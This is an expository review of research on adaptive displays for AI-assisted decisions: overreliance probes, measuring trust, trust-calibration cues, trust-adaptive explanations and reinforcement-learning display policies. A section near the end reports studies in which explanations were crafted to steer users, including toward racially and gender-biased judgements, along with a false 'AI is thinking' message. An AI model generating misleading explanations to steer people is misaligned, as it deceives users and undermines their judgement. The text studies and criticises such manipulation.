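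A probe question is a case with a known answer on which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice, to see whether the user follows it. In the first experiment, 147 people saw a probe about every fourth case during the first ten minutes. Swaroop and colleagues then split them in half by how often they had followed suboptimal advice, and called the half that did so more often overreliers. Easy probes identified overreliers better than hard ones, presumably because almost anyone may follow the AI on a hard case. For the next experiment, they chose easy probes in the human-first order. With two probes, which took about six minutes to reach, they could classify people with 92% accuracy.

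That figure needs some caution. Swaroop and colleagues describe it as a prediction of later behaviour, but they classified people by all their answers in the first half, which appear to include answers to the probes. Each of the four types of probe also went to a different group, so only about 37 people saw the best type.

The second experiment, with 526 participants, used two probes and then changed the display. The rule came from the team's earlier data on the same task under time pressure:

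| | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Overrelier | AI-first | No advice |
| Everyone else | Human-first on easy cases, AI-first on hard ones | AI-first |

The rule hides doubtful advice from people who would probably copy it. People who tend to check advice still see it, because checking a wrong answer can solve part of the puzzle. Some participants got the rule for their own group, and others got the rule for the opposite group, a condition Swaroop and colleagues call maladaptive. The rest saw either the AI's advice first in every case or a random mix of displays. The table shows how far participants scored above or below the AI, in points out of 100.

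| Display | Overreliers | Everyone else | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the person's own group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Rule for the opposite group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| AI-first on every case | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mixture | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the rule personalised for them than with any other display, and they beat the AI. Differences between displays were not significant for the other participants or for all participants combined. The personalised rule also slowed down the people who did not overrely, who took 51 seconds per case, compared with 44 when the AI always went first and 40 with the opposite rule.

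These results raise doubts about whether the display needed to be matched to the user's group. People who did not overrely scored 8 points above the AI when they received the opposite rule, which was the one meant for overreliers. If everyone had received that rule, the average would have been roughly 6 points above the AI, compared with 4 for the personalised version. The differences are too small to show that one rule for all is better. But in this task, hiding the advice when the AI was uncertain seems to have helped overreliers without harming anyone else, and a system can do that without testing its users.

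The rule also looked better with the simulated AI than it would in a hospital. The simulated AI was uncertain whenever its advice was wrong and certain whenever its advice was best or second-best, so the rule removed every wrong answer from the overreliers' screens. A real model gives some wrong answers with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence, so hiding its low-confidence advice would remove some good advice and leave some errors on the screen.

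The display may also change the habit it responds to. In the first experiment, people saw a mixture of displays for ten minutes, and those who did not overrely learned to check the AI's answer, so they followed wrong advice only 22% of the time. In the second experiment, the display changed after about six minutes. Among people who did not overrely, those who then got the personalised rule followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those who continued with the mixture. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that six minutes was too short to learn to check. A system that classifies users early and never tests them again could therefore make careful users less careful.

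### Would a questionnaire do instead?

If some stable trait predicted overreliance, a questionnaire would be simpler than a probe. The most studied candidate is need for cognition, a person's liking for effortful thought. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". People who score high might examine the AI's advice more carefully. Some researchers already use the trait to choose displays through reinforcement learning, which improves its choices based on their results.

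The evidence on need for cognition is inconsistent. Overreliers scored lower on the trait in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, but not significantly lower in the second, which had more than three times as many participants. The trait had no significant effect on trust or reliance in the dermatologist study, and Küper and colleagues suggest this was because their AI offered nothing to think about beyond its rating. Cau and Spano's findings, described earlier, were also mixed.

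Another trait, actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to consider opinions that differ from one's own), was clearly lower among overreliers in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. The first experiment did not measure this trait. In that experiment, adding personality traits, response time and overall reliance to the results of two probes did not improve the classification at all.

### Wrong advice outside a simulation

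A hospital cannot deliberately give a doctor wrong advice about a patient who needs treatment. Swaroop and colleagues also note that doctors would recognise a fake patient, and a doctor who knows she is being tested may be more careful than usual. Airport baggage screening already uses similar tests to keep staff alert, but screeners look at images all day, and a planted image can pass for a real one. Radiology and dermatology are the closest equivalents in medicine. A hospital could add an old scan with a known diagnosis to a radiologist's list, attach wrong advice, and reveal the test as soon as she answered.

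Even then, tests take time, and doctors may trust the system less once they know that some of its advice is deliberately false. They would need to agree to the tests in advance. A hospital could avoid deception during real work by running the tests only in training sessions, though doctors may behave differently in a quiet session than on a busy night.

The alternative is to wait for the AI's own mistakes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor will see an average of two errors in 40 cases, and the hospital may not learn of them for weeks. Many of those errors will also be on hard cases, which are less useful for learning about her habits.

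### Guessing expertise from typing

Chatbots can also use information about how users type their questions. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. For each question, the students rated their own expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert. A language model then estimated that rating from the question's wording and from how the student had typed it, including the time between keystrokes, the typing speed and the number of corrections. The model also used ten of the same student's questions with their ratings.

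Considering both what students write and how they type it can correct mistakes that either source would cause alone. One student asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. The wording suggested a novice who wanted an overview, but the student typed the technical terms quickly and evenly, and the system correctly classified the student as an expert. Another student typed fluently about chemistry but asked only for a basic explanation, and the system correctly classified that student as a beginner.

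The estimates were off by an average of 0.40 levels, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method. That method is a weak baseline, because more than half of the questions were rated "novice" and a program that always answered "novice" would be off by only about 0.95 levels across the whole set. Wording alone gave an error of 0.49, so typing habits added little. Estimates were worse when the ten examples came from other people, because typing habits vary widely from person to person.

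Students preferred answers that matched their level. In a follow-up with 16 of them, average satisfaction was 3.59 out of 5 for ordinary answers, 4.01 when the chatbot used the student's own rating and 3.98 when it used the system's estimate. Higher satisfaction does not show that people made better decisions. The system also learned to predict how students rated themselves, so it would probably rate an overconfident doctor as an expert. If self-ratings are good enough, the display could ask for them, although asking before every question would soon become tiresome.

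Park and colleagues warn that typing also reflects tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment. A specialist who types slowly at the end of a night shift could get explanations meant for a beginner. Typing patterns can also help identify a person, so a hospital that recorded them would have to protect its staff's privacy.

### Users in the wrong group

Some mistakes in sorting users do more harm than others. If the system takes an expert for a novice, she may lose a few seconds to text she doesn't need, but a novice taken for an expert may not understand the advice well enough to question it. In the alien task, overreliers who got the wrong group's rule scored 6 points lower than those who got their own, while the same mistake did not significantly affect anyone else's accuracy. When the system is unsure about a user, it should therefore choose the display that does less harm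 if the guess is wrong.

The number of doctors wrongly flagged as overreliers depends on how common overreliance is. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliers as half of their participants. Suppose instead that 10 doctors out of 100 overrely, and that a test classifies 92% of each group correctly. It will flag about 9 of the 10 overreliers and about 7 of the other 90, so more than two in five flagged doctors will be in the wrong group. Among doctors like the dermatologists, who seldom followed the AI, hiding advice from those 7 could make their underreliance worse. A hospital could limit the harm by telling doctors how the system has classified them and letting them correct it, much as Ma and colleagues let participants edit the rules that described their decisions. But doctors who don't realize they overrely on the AI may change a correct classification to a wrong one.

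## Measuring trust and adapting to it

A doctor's habit of following or ignoring advice may last for months, but her trust in an AI can change within a shift. If the AI misses a blood clot in the morning, she may ignore its good advice in the afternoon. If it makes no mistakes for a week, she may stop checking its advice. Some adaptive displays try to adjust to these changes by giving her more reasons to accept the advice when her trust is low and more reasons to doubt it when her trust is high. To do this, the system has to measure her trust while she works.

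### Ways to measure trust

| Measure | Advantage during work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A rating after each case, such as 0 to 10 | It is quick and follows changes from case to case | One number cannot separate trust from distrust, and the user must stop to give it |
| A questionnaire | It covers several aspects of trust | It takes too long to repeat often, so it misses changes between cases |
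| Choices, such as accepting advice or doing a task by hand | It needs no questions | Choices also depend on self-confidence, time and effort |
| Gaze, heart rate or brain activity | It can run continuously | It often needs special equipment, and stress or a hard case may produce the same signal |

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often has 12 statements, seven about trust and five about distrust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automation in general. Researchers often reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all 12 into one score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested this practice with 1,485 people, who rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. A single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted them acceptably. A doctor could therefore trust and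 distrust the same AI, for instance because it is usually right but fails badly on pregnant patients. Some of the separation between trust and distrust may come from the wording, since people often answer negative statements differently from positive ones.

The same problem affects ratings collected after each case. A 5 out of 10 could come from a doctor with no opinion or from one with strong reasons on both sides. Scharowski and colleagues also warn that researchers rarely validate single questions and often use them in only one study, which makes results hard to compare.

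A trust score does not show whether the trust is justified. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) offers a guideline for interpreting scores on another questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, because designers should aim for an appropriate level of trust, not the highest one. Asking people whether their trust is appropriate does not show whether it is justified either, because someone who trusts a bad system too much may feel sure that the trust is well placed. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that people who trusted a system more were also more likely to say that their trust matched its performance. The survey did not measure that performance.

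Users' choices are easier to record. Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers call them "demonstrated trust", but Scharowski and colleagues argue that studying behaviour alone does not measure trust. Physical signals may reflect the user's state of mind but are hard to interpret, so researchers often combine them with behaviour, as Akash and colleagues did when they estimated drivers' trust and workload partly from gaze.

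### Inferring overtrust from choices

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) developed a way to detect excessive trust without asking the user anything. It uses three probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the AI does a task correctly.
- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto.
- P_man is the chance that the user does the task correctly by hand.

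In the simplest sense, overtrust means that P_trust is higher than P_auto. Because a system cannot observe P_trust directly, Okamura and Yamada used a different test. They say that a user overtrusts the AI when:

P_trust > the user's own estimate of P_man, and P_man > P_auto

A person overtrusts the AI when she thinks it is better at a task than she is, but she is actually better. The system infers her belief from her choice to hand over the task. To tell whether she is actually better, it needs estimates of how well she and the AI perform under the current conditions. Undertrust is the reverse, when she does a task herself that the AI would do better.

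The system shows a warning cue only when the user wrongly hands over a task and did the same in at least one of the previous two tasks.

This test detects a poor choice between doing the task oneself and using the AI, which is not quite the same as inaccurate trust. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and thinks the AI is 95% reliable when it is 80% reliable. She gets no warning because using the AI is still the better choice. Another user knows that the AI is 60% reliable but thinks she is right only 50% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. The system would warn her about overtrust although she misjudged only her own accuracy. A user might also prefer the AI because it is faster, and Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting P_man for such preferences.

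### The drone experiment

To test the method, Okamura and Yamada asked people to fly a simulated drone along a road and look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. The researchers told participants that people were right about 75% of the time, and an on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

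The researchers analysed the 116 of 194 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. The other 78 had accidentally flown too far from the route. One group received no cues, and four groups each received a different cue when the system detected overtrust. The storm figures below cover the checkpoints where cues could appear.

| Cue | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct inspections in the storm |
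|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The written message was "This choice might not be a good idea." People who saw it inspected far more of the road by hand during the storm than people without cues. They were also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. Their accuracy was 12 percentage points higher, but the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant. The groups had only 18 to 29 people each, so the experiment could have missed a real improvement.

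People without cues kept using the drone even though the indicator showed that it had become unreliable. This differs from McGuirl and Sarter's finding that continual confidence updates helped pilots deal with icing. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants noticed the indicator but had too little time to learn what it meant for the drone's performance.

The written message may have worked because it was practically an instruction to choose differently, which people could have followed without changing their opinion of the drone. The warnings were also nearly always justified, because people inspecting by hand in the storm were right more than 80% of the time. A hospital system would sometimes misjudge who was better at a task, but this experiment does not show how people would respond to false warnings, and it did not test cues for undertrust.

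### Predicting whether a cue will help

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to predict the effect of a cue before showing it. Their method, Pred-RC, estimates the probability that the user will give a task to the AI if she sees the cue, and the probability if she does not. It compares both with p, the AI's chance of success:

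gap with the cue = |probability of using the AI with the cue − p|

gap without the cue = |probability of using the AI without the cue − p|

The system shows the cue if it makes the gap smaller by more than a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer cues.

In one case from the experiment, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The method predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would use the AI with the cue and a 34.9% chance without it. The cue would therefore reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the participant's predicted chance of using it from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points. The system showed the cue, and the participant correctly used the AI.

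In a study by Fukuchi and Yamada, participants chose whether to read distorted letters and numbers in each of 60 images themselves or let an AI do it. They were sometimes shown the AI's confidence as a cue. Fukuchi and Yamada trained a neural network on the choices of 151 people who had received these cues at random. The network predicted choices with up to 81.6% accuracy from each person's history, including which images they had seen, when they had received cues and what they had chosen.

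The researchers then tested Pred-RC on 52 new people. When cues appeared at random, people who received fewer of them made worse choices about when to use the AI. With Pred-RC, the number of cues made little difference. This suggests that a display can leave out many confidence figures without worsening these choices, although the groups compared came from two separate rounds of recruitment.

Pred-RC failed one participant who watched the AI get three images wrong in a row and then stopped using it. The system had a limited number of cues and showed none during the first five images. On the fifth, it predicted a 96% chance that she would use the AI, whether or not it showed a cue. She read the image herself, although the AI would have been right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect their model had learned to associate the image's blue background with high reliance and gave too little weight to the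 failures she had just seen.

Pred-RC also doesn't account for the user's own ability. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right and the user has a 70% chance, the user should rely on the AI every time, but Pred-RC is designed to produce an 85% chance that she does. This mattered less in the experiment, where the AI's chance of success was usually close to 0% or 100%. It could matter more in a diagnosis where neither the doctor nor the AI is certain.

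### A classifier that asks for help

A system can also affect trust by telling users when it may be wrong. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier that asked its user for help. To estimate the classifier's confidence, they trained a second neural network to output 1 when the classifier's label was right and 0 when it was wrong. They compared this learned confidence with the highest score the classifier itself gave to any label.

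In the first round, the classifier requested help whenever its confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. If the user ignored a request, the threshold fell by five points, making requests less frequent. If she stepped in without a request, it rose by five points. In the second round, a model predicted the user's trust from the classifier's past accuracy, its confidence and her responses to its requests. Another model then determined whether to request help based on this prediction and the classifier's current confidence.

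Eight people took part in each round. Each person labelled 50 images with each of the two versions of the classifier, and had five seconds per image to decide whether to help. Both versions were right 80% of the time. The table gives the first-round results.

| | Ordinary score | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Times the user stepped in when the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors the user let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
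| Final accuracy | 90% | 95% |

People also reported about 34% more trust in the version with learned confidence, and about 52% more in the second round. The higher trust came with fewer errors of both kinds, so people were not simply accepting more of the classifier's labels.

The experiment shows the value of confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. It does not show that predicting trust helps, because both versions used the same kind of adaptive requests and no group went without them. The participants were engineers and scientists at the laboratory that built the system, and all had experience with AI. The images showed clear, single objects such as ships and dogs, so participants could usually give the right answer when prompted. A doctor prompted about a difficult diagnosis may not know the answer either.

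### Explanations that depend on trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports the most direct test of adapting explanations to users' trust. Participants each worked through 30 cases in the human-first order and saw the AI's confidence with its advice. After each case, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The system used this rating to choose the display for the next case.

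Lay participants with a university degree answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for simulated patients. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors. Working alone, the lay people were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time when its confidence was calibrated. In some of the science experiments, the AI was instead overconfident and was right 64% of the time.

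Srinivasan and Thomason first kept the display unchanged and examined cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. This does not prove that trust caused the errors, because the analysis combined cases from all users. Some of the difference could be between trusting and sceptical doctors, rather than from changes in each doctor's trust.

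The researchers then tried four changes to the display. A supporting explanation gave three or four sentences in favour of the AI's answer, and users had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision. A counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The other two changes only slowed people down. The table shows the effects of each change, compared with a display that never changed, at the trust levels where the change applied.

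| Trust rating | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Supporting explanation | Underreliance fell by 13–31%; accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Counter-explanation | Overreliance fell by 10–23%; accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Above 8 | 10-second pause after the advice | Fewer reliance errors and better accuracy |
| Below 5 | "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice | No clear improvement |

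An explanation that makes people accept more right advice could also make them accept more wrong advice, so Srinivasan and Thomason added the overreliance and underreliance rates together. Across the different tasks and AI systems, supporting explanations at low trust reduced this total by 9–38%, and counter-explanations at high trust reduced it by 19–36%. A display that gave supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust had the best overall accuracy in the two tasks where they tested it.

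Explanations shown in every case worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. In the science task with the calibrated AI, they increased underreliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these people had seen many misleading explanations and stopped believing them. Constant counter-explanations also helped less than those shown only at high trust. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanations.

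The pause's success suggests that the explanations may have worked partly by giving people time to think again. At least the supporting explanations came with a pause. The "AI is thinking..." message does not settle this, because it delayed the advice instead of giving people more time to consider it. A fairer comparison would give people with low trust a 15-second wait after the advice but no explanation.

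Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the method with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. For each question, the model produced ten answers with reasons. The system showed the most common answer and used the percentage of the ten that gave it as the confidence figure. It took supporting explanations from the reasons for that answer and counter-explanations from the reasons for the other answer, if any of the ten had chosen it.

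| Trust before the case | Result | Fixed display | Trust-adaptive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Accuracy when the user and AI first disagreed | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The results were similar to those with the simulated AI. However, this test had only two groups of 30 people, and neither group always saw explanations, so it cannot show that adapting to trust was better than explaining every answer. The model was also small and dated from 2024. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on school science questions, and people might trust it differently.

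### Whether the method would work in a hospital

The results at low and high trust come from few people. Most participants had only a handful of cases in which their trust was extreme and they disagreed with the AI. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated error rates for each person separately, most groups had fewer than 10 people with at least three suitable cases. The general pattern was the same, but a few unusual participants could have influenced it.

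The display could also affect who had low trust. If supporting explanations restored some people's trust, those whose trust stayed below 5 might be more sceptical than the people below 5 in the other group. Comparing the low-trust people in each group would then reflect this difference as well as the effect of the explanations. Comparing all cases would avoid this problem, but the improvements there were smaller and the researchers did not test their statistical significance.

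Participants also learned the correct answer after every case. An emergency doctor may wait hours for a scan, or never learn what happened to a patient she sent home. Without this feedback, her trust may depend on how often the AI agrees with her. A hospital would also need trust ratings, and a doctor is unlikely to give one after every patient. Asking for ratings did not seem to affect behaviour in the experiment, where lay people were right in 61.9% of disagreements when they gave ratings and 60.2% when they did not.

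Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to infer trust from what had happened in earlier cases. One method updated an estimate, τ, after each case:

new τ = r × (2a − 1) + (1 − r) × old τ

Here a is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest case counts. The estimate starts at 0. If r is 0.2, it rises to 0.20 after one right answer and 0.36 after two, then falls to about 0.09 after a wrong one. Other methods used the AI's accuracy over the last five cases, the difference between its accuracy and the user's, or a regression model.

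None of them worked well. On new users, their estimates correlated with people's own ratings at between 0.25 and 0.51. The researchers also measured how well each method detected moments of low or high trust, using an F1 score that reaches 1 only when a method finds every such moment without false alarms. No method scored above 0.5. A method with that score might miss half of the moments of low trust, and half of its alerts might be false.

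One reason may be that people react differently to the same result. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research in which changes in trust depended on users' expectations of the AI as well as on whether it was right. Warmsley and colleagues had more success, with predictions typically within about two points of people's ratings on a 100-point scale. But their participants saw their previous and average ratings each time they gave a new one, which probably kept the ratings steady and made them easier to predict.

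Low trust may also be correct. The doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI on average, so they had some reason to doubt it. Scharowski and colleagues argue that people should distrust an untrustworthy system, yet a rule that adds supporting explanations when trust is below 5 applies whether the AI is good or bad. In the science task, these explanations helped most with the overconfident AI, which was less accurate than the users. Even a weak AI is right in some disagreements, and an explanation can help people recognise those cases. But a doctor who has correctly concluded that a system is unreliable should not have to justify her doubt in every case.

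High trust can also be justified. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree in 100 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 90 of them. A counter-explanation reduces her acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and of right advice by 5. It prevents 2 errors in the 10 cases where the AI is wrong but causes 4.5 in the 90 where it is right. The sum of her error rates in the two groups of cases would fall by 15 points, but she would make 2.5 more errors overall. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare trust with the AI's actual accuracy instead of using fixed limits.

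### When correction becomes manipulation

A display that changes people's trust can also push them towards a decision they would reject if they knew how the display worked. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that the same method can help people or mislead them. They collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks, including predicting income and whether a defendant would reoffend. They then trained a model to predict each decision from the facts of the case, the AI's recommendation and an explanation of how much each fact had contributed to that recommendation. The model correctly predicted 65% to 79% of decisions, depending on the task.

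Li and Yin then used this model to search for explanations that would lead people to a chosen decision. The search began with random numbers and required only that the explanation as a whole still supported the AI's recommendation. The explanation did not have to reflect how the AI had reached that recommendation.

In one set of experiments, the researchers chose explanations to make people more likely to predict high incomes for men than for women, or reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. People's decisions became significantly less fair, even though the AI's recommendations were the same as in the comparison groups. In another set, the researchers used the method to help people decide correctly, and performance improved in most tasks. People generally did not notice anything wrong with the explanations in either set.

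Good intentions are therefore not enough to make such a display acceptable. If the system shows a doctor a false reason to lead her to the right diagnosis, she cannot use that reason to judge the next patient. She also cannot tell whether the designers chose it to help her or to sell more tests.

Srinivasan and Thomason state that nobody should use models of trust to misrepresent the AI's beliefs, and they recommend telling users about such models. Some of their own displays would be hard to defend by that standard. The "AI is thinking..." message was false because there was no extra computation. They also had the language model GPT-4o write a "convincing" explanation for every option, including the wrong ones. A wrong diagnosis could therefore come with as persuasive an argument as a right one, and the argument did not reflect how the simulated AI had chosen its answer. The test with LLaMA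 was closer to honest practice because its explanations came from reasons the model had produced while answering the question.

One useful test of a method for adjusting trust is whether it would still work if the doctor knew about it. A forced pause probably would, because she still has the extra time to think, but a false message about thinking probably would not. A system should also avoid hiding relevant evidence to adjust her trust. If she sees only the reasons for an embolism when her trust is low, and only the reasons against it when her trust is high, her view of the patient depends partly on her opinion of the software. The display could keep both sets of reasons available and change only which one opens first.

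The hospital would also need to decide what counts as success. A company paid each time doctors use its system may prefer a display that leads them to accept more of its advice, while one that fears lawsuits over wrong advice may prefer too many warnings. If the hospital counted correct decisions and weighed the harm of each kind of error, it would be harder for a company to present either kind of display as a correction of doctors' trust.

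Even an honest counter-explanation can mislead if the doctor does not know why it appeared. She may think the AI is unsure about this patient, when the system showed the counter-explanation only because she gave a high trust rating after the previous patient. A short label could give the reason, but Srinivasan and Thomason did not test whether counter-explanations still help when users know what triggered them.

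## Learning from data which help to show

Srinivasan and Thomason's display changed when trust ratings fell below 5 or rose above 8. Fixed rules like this are easy to read, but hard to write when the right display depends on a combination of the case, the AI's confidence, and the doctor's skill and habits. With reinforcement learning, a program can instead learn from records of past decisions which display led to the best results in each situation.

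### States, actions and rewards

The designer has to specify the states, the actions and the reward. A state is the information the system has when it selects a display, such as the type of case, the AI's confidence and the doctor's past accuracy. The actions are the available displays. The reward is a number that measures the result, for example 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the program looks for the policy that yields the most reward.

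Suppose two emergency doctors see similar patients, and the AI suggests a pulmonary embolism with 60% confidence both times. One doctor has a strong record on such cases and the other a weak one. The table gives invented figures for how often doctors like them were right with each display.

| Display | Strong record | Weak record |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80% | 50% |
| Advice | 74% | 60% |
| Advice with explanation | 76% | 64% |
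| Explanation alone | 78% | 58% |

The best policy gives the first doctor no advice and the second doctor the advice with an explanation. If they see equal numbers of patients, they will be right 72% of the time on average. A rule that used only the AI's confidence would have to show both doctors the same screen, and they would then be right at most 70% of the time on average.

The program has to estimate these figures. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a value Q for each display in each state, which is the total reward the program expects from using it. After each decision it updates that value:

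new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later cases count. If Q is 0.60, α is 0.1 and γ is 0, a right decision raises Q to 0.64 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.54. The program counts only the current case when γ is 0. With γ close to 1, it will choose a display that gives a worse result now if that display leaves the doctor better prepared for the next patients.

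### Trust and workload as hidden states

A system cannot observe a doctor's trust or workload directly. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) handled this in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* with a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which part of the state is hidden and the system keeps updating the probability of each value it could have.

Participants searched 15 buildings in a simulated military mission. Searching in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, but participants lost another 20 if there were gunmen inside. A robot scouted each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. With low transparency, the robot reported only whether it had found gunmen and which armour to wear. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and high transparency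 also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

In the model, trust and workload could each be high or low. Akash and colleagues inferred trust from whether people followed the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to respond. They assumed that both could shift with each new recommendation, depending on its content, whether the last one had been right and how much the robot revealed. They estimated the chances of these shifts from 196 people who had used all three versions. The reward combined two penalties, both in seconds:

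reward = ζ × (−time lost through the choice of armour) + (1 − ζ) × (−time taken to respond)

With ζ at 0.50, the resulting policy never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed the images when trust was probably very high, so that people could catch the robot's mistakes.

Akash and colleagues tested these policies on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. Always showing the thermal images led to the best decisions, while low and medium transparency led to faster responses. The adaptive displays fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency but took longer. The statistical tests compared all the displays at once (χ² = 229.6 for decisions and 230.1 for response times), so they show that the choice of display affected both measures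 but not how much any adaptive display helped. A designer could use ζ to balance speed and accuracy, but showing the images in a random half of the buildings might also have produced a compromise, and the researchers did not test this.

Trust, as defined in the model, is also very close to reliance. People in the high-trust state followed the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and those in the low-trust state rejected it 99.7% of the time. If the estimated probability that a participant's trust is high is 80% and she then rejects a recommendation, the estimate falls to about 8%. The hidden state therefore adds little information beyond her last choice.

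That choice could have had other causes. With no further evidence, following a recommendation of light armour took an average of 9 seconds (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. A participant who always wore heavy armour made the best choice, but the model would count her rejections of light armour as low trust.

### Learning one person's needs from the first case

Akash and colleagues fitted one model to everyone. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the user and learns which kind of help suits them as they work. It uses a contextual bandit, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that accounts for only the reward on the current case.

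For each kind of help, Modiste estimates the chance that the user will make a mistake on the current case. Every estimate starts at 50%. One version then averages her errors on the most similar earlier cases, and another models her chance of error as a linear function of the case's features. Modiste picks the help with the lowest estimated error, adjusted so that it sometimes tries kinds of help for which there is little evidence. After each answer, the user and the system both receive feedback on whether she was right.

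Bhatt and colleagues tested the tool on 80 online participants. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 images, with either no help, a model's prediction or the combined labels of several annotators. The researchers had corrupted some images so that the best help depended on the animal. The other 50 participants answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, either alone or with answers from text-davinci-003, an older language model. The comparison groups either got the same help every time or followed a population-wide policy, which used a majority vote among policies learned from ten people.

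In the last ten image cases, people using the version of Modiste based on similar cases made significantly fewer errors than every other group (p < 0.001). On the questions, people using either version did better than people without help, but no better than those who always saw the language model's answer. Most participants did better with the model's answers, so personalisation brought little further benefit.

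The researchers also ran simulations based on the answers of 20 other people. For simulated users who needed different help on different cases, the table shows how many percentage points their error rate was above the lowest they could have achieved.

| Help | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 22 |
| Always the model's answer | 35 | 12 |
| Always the annotators' labels | 27 | not used |
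| Population-wide policy | 15 | 12 |
| Modiste, straight-line version | 19 | 7 |
| Modiste, similar cases | 8 | 5 |

These figures suggest that a personal policy can help people whose strengths vary by topic. The test with real people is weaker evidence, because each policy in the image task had only five participants, who gave 50 answers between them in the last ten cases. The researchers also corrupted the images in the same way for everyone, so the gain there probably came more from matching the help to the animal than to the person.

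### Learning from other people's decisions

Modiste can discover that a display is poor only by trying it on real cases. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from stored decisions, so developers can inspect the policy before anyone relies on it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments testing this approach, with 316 and 964 people. The 2026 journal version, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports the same experiments.

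Participants read short descriptions of fictional people and chose the better of two sets of exercises for each. An expert in kinesiology had decided the right answers. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, pilates and yoga were better than running and rope skipping. The system could show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. Its state had five parts:

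- the factor that decided the question (exercise intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition)
- whether the AI's recommendation was right
- the participant's accuracy so far on questions about that factor
- her score on three opening questions
- her need for cognition, rated high or low

The first part of the state had four possible values and the others had two each, which gave 64 states. Buçinca and colleagues collected 24 decisions from each of 142 people, with randomly chosen help, and used Q-learning to find policies for different goals.

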